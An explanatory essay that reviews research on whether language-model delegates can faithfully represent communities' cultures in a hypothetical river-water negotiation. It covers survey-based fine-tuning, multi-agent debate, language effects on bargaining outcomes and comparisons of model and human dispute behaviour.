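Here p is the original probability of an option, r is its number on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is the value that keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a simulated villager gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 64, 32 and 4 per cent, for an average answer of 1.40. Doubling the temperature without the correction changes the probabilities to 51, 36 and 13 per cent and raises the average to 1.62. The correction shrinks these probabilities by a further 40 per cent with each step up the scale, then rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, giving 66, 28 and 6 per cent. This returns the average to 1.40, with a variance of 0.36 compared with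 the original 0.32.

The researchers set the temperature using people's answers to the other questions. In their charts, the corrected answers vary about as much as real ones. However, the correction adds variety by making each simulated person less certain, so it doesn't show a negotiator which households object. If the model wrongly predicts that nearly everyone upstream supports the elders, the correction will also keep that wrong average.

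### Training on a country's survey answers

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used a form that needs less computation because it keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They wrote 63 personas, each combining a country (China, Slovakia or the United States) with a sex, an age group and a level of education. For each persona, they asked the models 100 times how important God was, from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with those of real people who fit the description. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the models' answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, divided by the largest distance possible.

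The five personas that the Polish model Bielik matched worst were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained it on the most common answers of Americans who fit these personas to 236 questions, none about religion. The training took less than 15 minutes. On questions about religion, the average distance for the five personas then fell from 0.34 to 0.28, an improvement of 17 per cent. They conclude that the model had learned "transferable cultural patterns".

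The results for the other personas suggest that the model had learned something cruder, and Czolgowski and Iyasele themselves say that the training pushed answers upwards for everybody. Of the 12 other American personas, six improved and six got worse. The Slovak personas, whose real counterparts are about as religious as Americans, improved by 10 per cent. The Chinese personas, whose counterparts are mostly secular, got worse by 50 per cent on average, and the five worst matches were now all Chinese. Higher answers were bound to help with Americans. Before the training, Bielik had answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, while 37 per cent of the real men chose 10.

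The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. It had mostly answered 7 or 8 for Chinese personas, although 52 per cent of Chinese respondents chose 1. After training on Chinese people's answers to other questions, it matched four of the five target personas worse, and its answers for the worst-matched persona moved even higher. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier training made it hard to change. It may also have learned to choose high numbers because Chinese respondents chose them on some of the training questions. The study used only one test question, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

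A larger study, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), shows how such training affects disagreement within a country. Ziaei trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others, using personas based on real respondents in 12 countries. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal and 0 means every persona gives the same answer.

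| Version of the 70-billion-parameter model | Answers exactly right | Spread, five WEIRD countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After survey training as well | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model treated the two groups of countries alike. Instruction tuning removed far more of the disagreement in the non-WEIRD countries than in the WEIRD ones. Survey training made individual answers more accurate but removed still more of the disagreement. In Nigeria, only 11 per cent of the real spread in answers remained. The gain in accuracy is also modest. Always giving the most common answer across all 12 countries would be right 52.6 per cent of the time, and giving the most common answer in the respondent's own country would be right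 63.2 per cent.

A model that has to make a single best guess inevitably loses some of the spread in people's answers, because people who fit the same description answer differently. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser would keep about 0.31 of the spread on average. The guesses for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept even less.

One test question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means never. Few people would want a delegate to argue for wife-beating, but anyone using these simulated Kenyans to plan a settlement would miss a danger that many Kenyan women face.

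Ziaei tried to make a smaller model match the real distribution by giving each answer a reward equal to the share of real people who gave it, but the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. This reward favours dropping the minority answer. If 60 per cent of a village says yes, a model that always answers yes earns 0.6 on average, while a model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Ziaei also tried taking 5 per cent of the answers from a different model without survey training. This raised Nigeria's spread from 0.13 to 0.36 on the questions set aside for the test, but there is no reason to think that the added dissent resembles the dissent of actual Nigerians.

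### Debate before one answer

Debate between models needs no further training or survey data. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, paired seven small models in all 21 combinations, without giving them cultural personas. The models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether a character's behaviour fitted local etiquette, broke it or did neither. Both models in a pair answered, commented on each other's answers and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided.

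Average accuracy rose from about 67 per cent for one model to 76.3 per cent after a debate. The larger model scored 79.2 per cent alone, so asking it directly would usually have been better. The debate itself had some effect, because the debaters' average scores had already risen to 69.1 and 74.2 per cent before the larger model took part. It also made accuracy slightly more equal across cultures, with accuracy for a cultural group rising, on average, from 96.0 to 97.2 per cent of the accuracy for English-speaking countries.

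Stating the relevant rule of etiquette in the prompt is much simpler than debate, and it helped more. All these prompts included the rule, and without it the seven models averaged only 49 per cent. The village may therefore gain more by writing down its rule about lost harvests than by arranging a debate between models. Because the prompts supplied the rule, Ki and colleagues mostly tested whether models can apply a rule they have been given, which is easier than knowing the rule.

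*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* assigns cultures to the debaters. Five personas answer an everyday question, such as one about food or festivals, then read one another's answers and look for common ground. Another model combines the results. When GPT-4o filled every role, the share of English answers that judges considered free of cultural bias rose from 47.6 to 57.6 per cent, averaged over eight judge models. When a panel of culturally prompted judges voted instead, the share rose from 69 to 86 per cent.

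The judges are a weak basis for these figures. One judge rated 10 per cent of GPT-4o's original answers as unbiased and another rated 99 per cent as unbiased, and debate barely changed either result. The largest improvement, from 60 to 94 per cent, came when GPT-4o judged its own work. The voting panel has the same weakness as the debate, since both rely on a model's account of what people from each culture think.

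The personas show how a correction can introduce stereotypes. The Western persona is an urban planner in Amsterdam whose values include "freedom" and "rational analysis". The East Asian one, a computer science student in Guangzhou, has "filial piety" and "face-saving", and a caterer in Amman has "family honor" and "religious duty". The African persona lives in Nairobi but believes in "Ubuntu", a term from the Nguni languages of southern Africa. Reasoning is listed among the Western persona's values but not the student's, although his studies presumably require it. Each debater then defends its persona's values against the others, so the final answer may be a compromise among five stereotypes.

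An answer that favours no culture might suit a mediator writing to both river communities, but a delegate who gave one would be failing in the role. The study rewards neutrality and does not compare the debaters' views with those of real people in Nairobi or Amman.

### Has the model learned the culture or the questionnaire?

Holding back some questions from the same survey is only a partial safeguard, because they can closely resemble the questions used. The value personas included how important God was to the respondent, and the test questions covered the importance of religion. The personas also included signing petitions, and the test questions covered boycotts and demonstrations. Ziaei trained on divorce and the importance of God, then tested on homosexuality and confidence in churches. Two of Ziaei's six test questions had also helped to determine the values written into the personas,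 although leaving them out did not change the main pattern. Zhang and colleagues checked their regional negotiation agents against this survey too, so the same doubt applies to those agents.

There is good evidence that models trained on survey data learn more than a list of answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that models trained on one series of American surveys predicted the spread of opinion on new topics with 32 to 46 per cent less error than the best alternatives, and on a separate American survey with 39 to 42 per cent less. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found improvements on new countries, new questions and a new survey, though the models did less well on new questions and their answers remained less varied than people's. Ziaei also cites Kolluri and colleagues, who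 trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Its predictions for new experiments were 26 per cent closer to people's responses than the untrained version's.

These results make it unlikely that the models simply memorised the questions. The results are weaker evidence about culture, because two of the three studies are American, and someone who knows which opinions Americans tend to hold together could predict many new answers without knowing how Americans behave.

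In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a task further from the questionnaire. They trained separate versions of a model on survey answers from ten cultures, then had each version judge whether texts in various languages were offensive. If the training had taught culture, the Korean version should have done best on Korean texts, the Turkish version on Turkish texts, and so on. They found no such pattern with Llama. The chat version of Llama did follow the instructions better after training. Its share of unusable answers fell from 21 to 11 per cent, which can raise a score without any gain in cultural understanding.

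Adding short scenarios about local norms to the survey data helped. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score any version achieved there, so a version that scored 30 where the best scored 40 would get 0.75. Llama's average rose from 0.76 to 0.89, while two other models gained only 0.02. The measure is also flawed, because ten identical versions would score a perfect 1. Still, the Llama result suggests descriptions of what people do can teach a model things that their ratings of God and family leave out.

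Interviews are another way to avoid relying on questionnaires. Ziaei reports that Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with individual Americans. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Because the agents worked from conversations, they could not have got this result by copying patterns from a country's completed questionnaires. Such interviews are too expensive for most international surveys, but interviewing 50 villagers upstream would take 100 hours, and the interviews could focus on water.

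## How the language of the talks changes the outcome

A delegate built from 50 interviews still has to negotiate in some language, and the two river communities may not share one. Their delegates could use the upstream language, the downstream language, or English, which most models work well in. In experiments from 2026, changing the language of the prompts and the talks changed how often two copies of the same model reached a deal, and on what terms.

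Switching language can change more than a model's wording, because models don't handle every language equally well. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) describes a common account in which a model converts text from any language into a shared internal form, which often leans heavily towards English, and then translates the result back. Meaning can get lost at either conversion. Models are also trained on different amounts and kinds of text in each language. Translated instructions may cause problems too, because they can be sterner or milder than the original.

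### What Claude expresses in 20 languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something with no single right answer. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 languages that people use most with Claude, which gave roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination. Claude then labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its own replies had expressed. As with the cultural map, the researchers looked for a few underlying scales behind the many labels, and they settled on four:

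| Scale | First end | Second end | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Going along with what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, humour, praise for the user's ideas | Correcting details, asking for evidence | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining and refining | Doing only what the user asked | English | Arabic |
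| Candour or execution | Admitting errors and uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident answer | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude might look warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers ask for encouragement more often, so the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's responses still differed between languages, most of all in warmth and candour. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. If the river communities each asked Claude about a draft agreement in their own language, one might hear mostly praise and the other mostly objections, and they would start the next round of talks with different ideas of what still needed fixing.

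The four scales account for only 15 per cent of the variation between conversations that remained after the adjustments. The study compared different conversations in each language, not translations of the same requests, so it could adjust only for the differences that its labels recorded. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. If Sonnet mistook ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth, part of the measured difference between languages would come from labelling errors.

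Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with a lot of text, and that the data for some languages may include more professional writing. It also leaves open how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have their own norms of conversation. The scales mostly describe manner, so a delegate could be warm in Hindi and rigorous in Russian while asking for the same number of irrigation days.

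Other research suggests that changing the language can affect more than a model's manner. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic, analytical ones in English. This difference does not by itself show that using a language makes a model adopt its speakers' values, or that the villagers need only address their delegate in their own language to be represented faithfully.

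### Different answers, but not the speakers' answers

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested that idea with 13 survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, tax evasion or political violence are justifiable. They asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every language used for the survey in a given country. Where a country had several languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each. For Switzerland, the weights were about 70 per cent German, 25 per cent French and 5 per cent Italian.

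They then compared how much people's answers differ between countries with how much the model's answers differ. The distance between two countries is the square root of the average squared difference between their answers. Suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 and homosexuality 9 on the ten-point scale, and people in another rate them 4 and 2. The differences are 4 and 7, so the distance is √((16 + 49) / 2), or about 5.7. If the model answers 8 and 8 in the first country's language and 7 and 6 in the second's, the distance is √((1 + 4) / 2), or about 1.6. The model's answers still differ between the two languages, but most of the disagreement between the countries is lost.

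The real results partly followed this pattern. GPT-4o-mini's answers varied considerably between languages, but languages from the same family did not reliably get similar answers. The answers matched real populations most closely in English-speaking and western European countries. Distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world shrank, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

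Most of the shrinking came from questions on sex, divorce, abortion and euthanasia, where the model's answers in all languages clustered around the views of WEIRD countries. The paper contradicts itself on whether this made the model too strict or too permissive for other countries, but too permissive is likelier because people in WEIRD countries are more accepting on these questions. The model condemned bribes, fare-dodging and tax evasion in nearly every language, more severely than people do. People reject political violence almost everywhere, but the model gave it a middling score in many languages, making countries that agree appear to disagree.

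GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and 13 questions are a narrow test. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that switching language brought answers closer to those of the country's people in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. The two findings are compatible, because the answers in each language can move a little towards those of its speakers and still be too similar across countries.

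A more basic problem is that people who share a language can have different cultures. Interviewers in Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Iraq all used Arabic, so the method of Vicario and colleagues gives those four countries identical scores on any question they share, whatever their people think. *Multilingual != Multicultural* included Portuguese because Brazil and Portugal share it but have distinct patterns of values. If the river communities spoke the same language, switching into it would influence their two delegates in the same way, even though they disagree about who should own the water.

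### The same bargain in English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested how the language of a negotiation affects its outcome. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 items from American classified advertisements, including cars, phones and furniture. The buyer and the seller each had a private target price. Some sellers were also told that they needed cash quickly. Buyers were told to be cooperative, told to be headstrong, or given neither instruction. Each combination of item and instructions ran three times in English and three times in Korean, for 432 attempted negotiations, two of which failed for technical reasons.

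The models reached agreement in 52.5 per cent of the English negotiations and 77.3 per cent of the Korean ones. Korean produced more deals for 11 of the 12 items, and the twelfth always sold in both languages. For comparison, telling the seller to hurry raised agreement by 29.9 points, so changing the language mattered almost as much as changing the seller's circumstances. The effect depended heavily on the buyer's instruction:

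| Instruction to the buyer | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Be cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Be headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Telling the buyer to be headstrong made a deal less likely in Korean, as one would expect, but somewhat more likely in English. Without that instruction, and with a seller in no hurry, 89 per cent of the English talks collapsed, usually because the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit and walked away. The instruction may have helped because it allows the buyer to concede, though slowly and only to save the deal. A village that tested its delegate's instructions only in English could therefore misjudge how they would work in Korean.

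The buyers' first offers were almost the same in both languages, and the difference appeared later. Eom and Khandwekar measured prices on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's. If a buyer hopes to pay $80 for a bicycle and the seller hopes for $100, one unit is $20. Sellers came down by 0.35 units more in Korean than in English, or about $7 on this bicycle. Buyers came up by slightly less in Korean, and the two sides ended 0.29 units closer together than in English.

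The paper's abstract attributes this to politeness, but the evidence is thin. Another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled whether negotiators softened their refusals and counteroffers. By its labels, sellers did so 11.7 per cent of the time in Korean and 3.6 per cent in English. Even in Korean, sellers left nearly nine in ten of these moves unsoftened, and nobody formally checked the labels against human judgement. The body of the paper, unlike the abstract, says that the labels do not establish a mechanism.

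When Qwen3.7 Flash took over both sides, agreement rose from 34.7 per cent in English to 48.6 per cent in Korean. This gap is smaller, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 28.7 points, so the true difference may be close to zero. The effect was also spread more evenly across the three kinds of buyer. In 12 of the negotiations meant to be in Korean, the models used only English, but excluding these did not change the result. The effect may have the same direction in more than one model, but its size evidently varies between models.

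### Why a lower price is not a better deal

Agreed prices averaged 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean, but these averages don't by themselves show that buyers should negotiate in Korean. A price exists only when there is a deal, and the two languages produced deals in different negotiations. Suppose three bicycles are for sale. In Korean all three sell, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, for an average of 0.3. In English only the third sells, at 0.6. The English average is twice as high, even though the only bicycle sold in both languages fetched the same price.

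Something like this could easily have happened here. Eom and Khandwekar gave each of the six combinations of buyer and seller equal weight in the averages, so the mix of buyers does not explain the gap. But some combinations produced very few deals. When buyers with no instruction faced sellers in no hurry, they closed 4 of 36 negotiations in English and 18 of 36 in Korean. Those 4 deals carry a sixth of the weight in the English average. Only two of the 12 items sold in every combination.

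Cooperative buyers are a partial exception, because they closed nearly every negotiation in both languages. They paid 0.94 in English and 0.70 in Korean when the seller was in no hurry, and 0.75 and 0.43 when the seller needed cash. The Korean discount looks real in this case, at least for this model and these prompts. It helps a delegate who is buying and hurts one who is selling. In Korean, sellers who needed cash almost always sold to tougher buyers, at an average of about 0.04, giving up nearly everything there was to bargain over. If the upstream delegate let slip that the canal needed urgent repairs, its village could end up in the same position, while a high rate of agreement made the talks look successful.

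These results don't describe how Koreans haggle, because the items were American, the prices were in dollars, and Gemini had translated the listings and instructions, with one fluent speaker checking them. The buyer, the seller and their instructions also all switched language together, so the experiment cannot show whether the Korean-speaking seller, the Korean-speaking buyer or a slightly milder translation of "headstrong" made the difference. Eom and Khandwekar propose pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse, which is closer to what two communities with different languages would face.

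### Three games in Indian languages

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, compared English with Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi in three games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the sale, a buyer and a seller settle a price, with 20 units of gain to share between them. In the exchange, each player holds a stock of two resources and tries to end up with as much as possible. The first version of the paper reported these averages:

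| | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: agreement | 98.2% | 87.6% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Sale: agreement | 97.4% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Sale: seller's gain, out of 20 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Exchange: agreement | 95.9% | 92.1% | 94.0% | 90.6% |
| Exchange: units traded | 16.6 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.3 |

In the ultimatum game, negotiating in Hindi caused more talks to fail than negotiating in English. The margins of error imply about 110 games per language. With that many games, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 11-point gap between English and Hindi, but it could explain the 2-point gap between English and Punjabi. Both players earned less on average in Hindi, almost entirely because failed talks paid nothing. When they agreed, the first player kept about 59 of the 100 units in both English and Hindi.

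The first version drew stronger conclusions than these figures support. It said that Indian languages make agreement less stable in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, yet in the sale all three produced slightly more deals than English. It also said that the choice of language can matter more than the choice of model. But in the English sale, GPT-4o gained about 20 units as a seller and the older GPT-3.5 lost between 7 and 12, so changing the model moved the result by at least 27 units, while switching from English to Punjabi moved it by about 4. Finally, the paper credited Indian languages with "richer exploration" in the exchange. The players did trade more, but their combined holdings were 60 units in every language, so the extra trading left them no better off as a pair.

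Its most striking claim was that sellers gained 12.3 of the 20 units in a fifth language, Marwadi. The first version attributed this to a stereotype of Marwadi people as shrewd traders, absorbed from the training text. That is possible, but in the exchange the player who moved first did worse in Marwadi than in any other language. The prompt could also have encouraged play-acting. It included the lines "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly", which the English games did not have. A model could interpret "accordingly" as a cue to bargain in the style it associates with Marwadi speakers, and the experiment would then measure the effect of a cultural persona as much as that of the language.

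The current version covers 4,320 games, leaves Marwadi out, and finds no significant difference between languages in how buyers and sellers split the gains. Both versions used old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two small Claude models from 2024) and forbade them to reason at length before answering, whereas most current models do. Sinha and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence about how speakers of these languages negotiate. A company that wrote "Hindi speakers reject more offers" into a delegate's instructions would be attributing the behavior of old models to hundreds of millions of people.

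Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five newer models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In this game, each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. The language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model. The Chinese and Arabic prompts were also flawed, because they listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture.

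In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models paid into a common fund, and cooperation collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English. The paper suggests that models interpret early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese, but a difference in the translated instructions could also explain the faster collapse.

### Negotiating in one language and reasoning in another

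Models that reason before they reply do not always reason in the language of the talks. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had copies of the same model play three cooperative and bargaining games in English, German and Italian. They gave each model a score from 0 to 100 that combined how often it followed the rules with how good the outcome was.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 averaged 95 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian. Without it, the averages were 63, 57 and 64, so reasoning made much more difference than language did. The scores of openly published models varied more between languages. In a game where players divide objects they value differently, OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 50 in English, 35 in German and 29 in Italian. All three are European languages with plenty of text online, while the upstream villagers' language may have very little.

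The openly published models usually sent their messages in the language of the game but reasoned in English. Only 6 per cent of their reasoning was in German during the German games, and 3 per cent was in Italian during the Italian ones. Claude 4 did 84 per cent of its reasoning in the language of the game in both cases. Hakimov and colleagues present this as a difference between open and commercial models, but Claude 4 was the only commercial model whose reasoning they could examine, because GPT-5's is hidden.

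Reasoning in English may well help a delegate bargain. *Skill Issue* (2026) pitted two copies of a small model against each other in games that included poker and a contest over dividing resources. Each copy received the game in a different language, a kind of pairing that the Korean experiment lacked. English was consistently the strongest language and Hebrew was among the weakest. Letting the model reason in a stronger language recovered up to 89 per cent of the lost performance, though the benefit varied from game to game. On that evidence, a downstream delegate that worked in English could have an advantage over an upstream delegate that didn't, even if both were copies of the same model.

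But a model that wins more games may still fail to keep a village's meaning intact. Hakimov and colleagues caution that a model reasoning in English may not properly understand concepts specific to another language or culture. The delegate could then shift from looking after water to owning it in its reasoning, while still using the elders' word in its messages. Villagers who read only the messages would have no reason to suspect this, and those who asked for the reasoning would need someone who reads English.

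## Whether model negotiators behave like people from the culture

A delegate could keep the elders' meaning in every message and still bargain in a way nobody upstream would, for example by proposing a compromise before exchanging any courtesies. To check this, researchers need to know how people from different cultures negotiate, and most of the evidence comes from Westerners. *Culture and getting to yes* (Gelfand, Severance and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 90 per cent of the samples behind the usual advice on win-win agreements come from the United States, Europe and other English-speaking countries. Latin America, Africa and the Middle East outside Israel together account for 2 per cent.

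### How people bargain in dignity, face and honour cultures

Angela Leung and Dov Cohen's theory of dignity, face and honour cultures covers bargaining as well as reactions to insults, and it links each type of culture to a kind of society. In a dignity culture, people are roughly equal and courts enforce contracts, so strangers can pursue their own interests openly. In a face culture, people earn respect by carrying out the duties of their place in a stable hierarchy. In an honour culture, a rival can take away a person's standing, so people need to look strong as well as trustworthy.

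These differences should affect what negotiators aim for. Two strangers in a dignity culture can start as equals, tell each other what they need and look for a deal that suits both. In a face or honour culture, they may first have to settle who ranks higher, and a negotiator who reveals her priorities gives the other side an advantage. We would therefore expect tougher tactics and smaller joint gains in face and honour cultures. Older theories that divided cultures into individualist and collectivist suggested that collectivists would cooperate more because they value harmony.

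*Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2016) compares negotiators in the United States (dignity), China (face) and Qatar (honour). Pairs from the same country negotiated a new business relationship in person. The Chinese and Qatari pairs used more competitive tactics than the Americans. Two of the researchers, Jimena Ramirez-Marin and Jingjing Yao, add in an IÉSEG interview, *International business negotiation*, that these pairs also shared less information, created less value overall and divided it less equally. Yao, who grew up in China, says that people there may seek harmony with friends and family but bargain aggressively with new business partners.

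The participants were students at prestigious universities, and only one country represented each type of culture. The river communities are also neighbours, not strangers starting a business. Ramirez-Marin mentions another study in which negotiators from honour cultures were more generous than those from dignity cultures as long as they did not feel threatened. A persona that told the upstream delegate to bargain hard because its village has an honour culture could therefore make the delegate behave less like the villagers.

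Gelfand and colleagues looked at the words people use. They analysed talks between 35 pairs of Americans and 29 pairs of Egyptians, recruited from the general public, who had up to an hour to settle a dispute between a property developer and a large shop. The shop wanted the right to sublet its space in a new mall, and the developer wanted control over who moved in. A creative agreement might allow subletting to tenants the developer approved. Two raters scored each agreement from 1 to 7 for how well it served both sides, and software counted certain kinds of words in the transcripts. The table shows how strongly each kind of language correlated with good agreements:

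| Kind of language | Examples | United States | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | because, solution, consider | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Moral integrity | honest, trust, responsible | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Virtue in general | together, respect, protect | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Protecting honour | reputation, firm, strong | −0.27 | 0.24 |

The language of reasoning was associated with better agreements in the United States and worse ones in Egypt. Many models would probably answer a grievance with reasons and options, a style associated with worse agreements among these Egyptians. But the samples are small, and neither correlation for protecting honour is statistically significant. The researchers also translated the Egyptian talks into English before counting words. Their list of integrity words includes "agree", "offer" and "help", which people may use more because the talks are already going well.

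The country averages also hide a large difference between Egyptian men and women. American agreements scored 4.20 on average and Egyptian ones 2.40, but pairs of Egyptian men averaged 3.75 and pairs of Egyptian women 1.13. That difference was larger than the one between the two countries, so a delegate that bargained like the average Egyptian would not bargain like either the men or the women.

### Thousands of quarrels over a jersey

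Most of these experiments concern deals, in which people who can't agree can usually look for another partner. The river communities can't replace each other as neighbours, so theirs is a dispute. Their situation is closer to the jersey quarrels in KODIS, the collection by Hale and colleagues. The researchers gave the buyer and the seller different versions of events and told each that the other had posted hostile reviews. About 18 per cent of these disputes ended with a participant walking out, even though this meant giving up part of a possible bonus, compared with 3.5 per cent of the talks in a similar collection about making deals.

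Anger seems to explain part of this. In deal-making, anger can win concessions by signalling that someone has reached their limit. In the disputes that collapsed, sellers responded to angry buyers with anger, and the buyers then became angrier. In the disputes that ended in agreement, sellers mostly did not retaliate, and buyers calmed down.

Hale and colleagues fitted a statistical model to disputes between Americans, using the emotions in the chat to predict how satisfied people were with the result. It explained 24 per cent of the variation in satisfaction among other Americans, 14 per cent among Mexicans and 5 per cent among South Africans. The figure for South Africans may be low because GPT-4o, which labelled the emotions, misread their messages, or because anger means something different in South Africa. In either case, a mediator trained on American disputes would be poor at predicting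 whether South Africans were satisfied with a settlement.

KODIS covers 75 countries but is a limited record of the world's cultures. Of the 1,315 pairs in which both people came from the same country, 826 were American. The researchers also grouped countries by participants' answers to a questionnaire about dignity, face and honour. The United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands fell into one group, much as the theory suggests, but Sweden was in a group by itself, and Mexico shared one with Poland, Greece and Turkey. No East Asian country had enough participants to be included in the grouping.

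### Models matched to people by personality

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared models with some of these people. It used 248 KODIS conversations in which both participants had completed a personality questionnaire. Pairs of models acted out the same dispute, 250 times for each of four models, with personalities drawn to match the distribution among the human participants.

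The researchers measured language by counting words in categories such as money, power and politeness. For anger, software scored each message, and they compared both the total and its rise and fall over the conversation. For strategy, they calculated how much of each conversation consisted of moves such as stating facts, making proposals, appealing to rights and issuing threats. Most of the scores are gaps:

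gap = |average difference between two human conversations − average difference between a model conversation and a human one|

A gap of 0 is the best possible score. The last column shows the total amount of anger, which was 0.29 for people.

| Model | Gap in dispute-related words | Gap in strategy | Amount of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.021 | 0.103 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.043 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
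| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.65 |

Claude's strategy was by far the closest to people's, but Claude expressed more than twice as much anger as people did. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how its anger rose and fell. Gemini walked out of 53 per cent of its disputes, while Claude walked out of almost none.

A gap near 0 does not show that a model reproduces the variety in human conversations. Suppose half of human conversations are 20 per cent competitive and half are 40 per cent competitive. Two picked at random differ by 10 points on average. If every one of a model's conversations is 30 per cent competitive, each also differs from every human conversation by 10 points. The gap is then 0, even though the model's conversations don't vary at all and none of them matches a human one. The models studied here may also vary too little, because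 Kwon and colleagues found that anger varied less among the models than among people.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personality affects models' behaviour as it affects people's. It compared Claude, Gemini and the smaller GPT-4o mini with the same human conversations as the first study. Agreeable negotiators won fewer points in all three models, although no personality trait significantly predicted how many points people won. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and strong negative emotions, were less likely to accept an offer, and no model reproduced this. The models reproduced a stereotype of agreeableness, much as personas with a nationality exaggerated how religious Indians are. Part of the effect may come from the design, because the researchers made agreeable agents give more weight to an apology.

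Most of the models also made proposals from the start and conceded earlier than people, who discussed facts first and then moved on to interests, proposals and concessions. Claude partly followed the human order. IÉSEG's article advises people who negotiate with partners from face and honour cultures to take extra time to build trust before discussing terms, so opening with proposals could cause trouble early in the negotiation.

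Claude de-escalated more than the other models in this study, although it had expressed the most anger in the earlier one. The two results are compatible because the anger score reflects a message's tone, while the strategy labels describe what the message does. For example, "I am furious, but I'll take down my review if you take down yours" is both angry and cooperative. However, GPT-4o assigned the strategy labels with only 81 per cent accuracy.

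Other comparisons found that models bargained differently from people. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, while two of the models tended towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which groups of models and groups of people gained about the same in total. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, whereas people conceded less and were refused more often. The totals alone would not have shown this difference.

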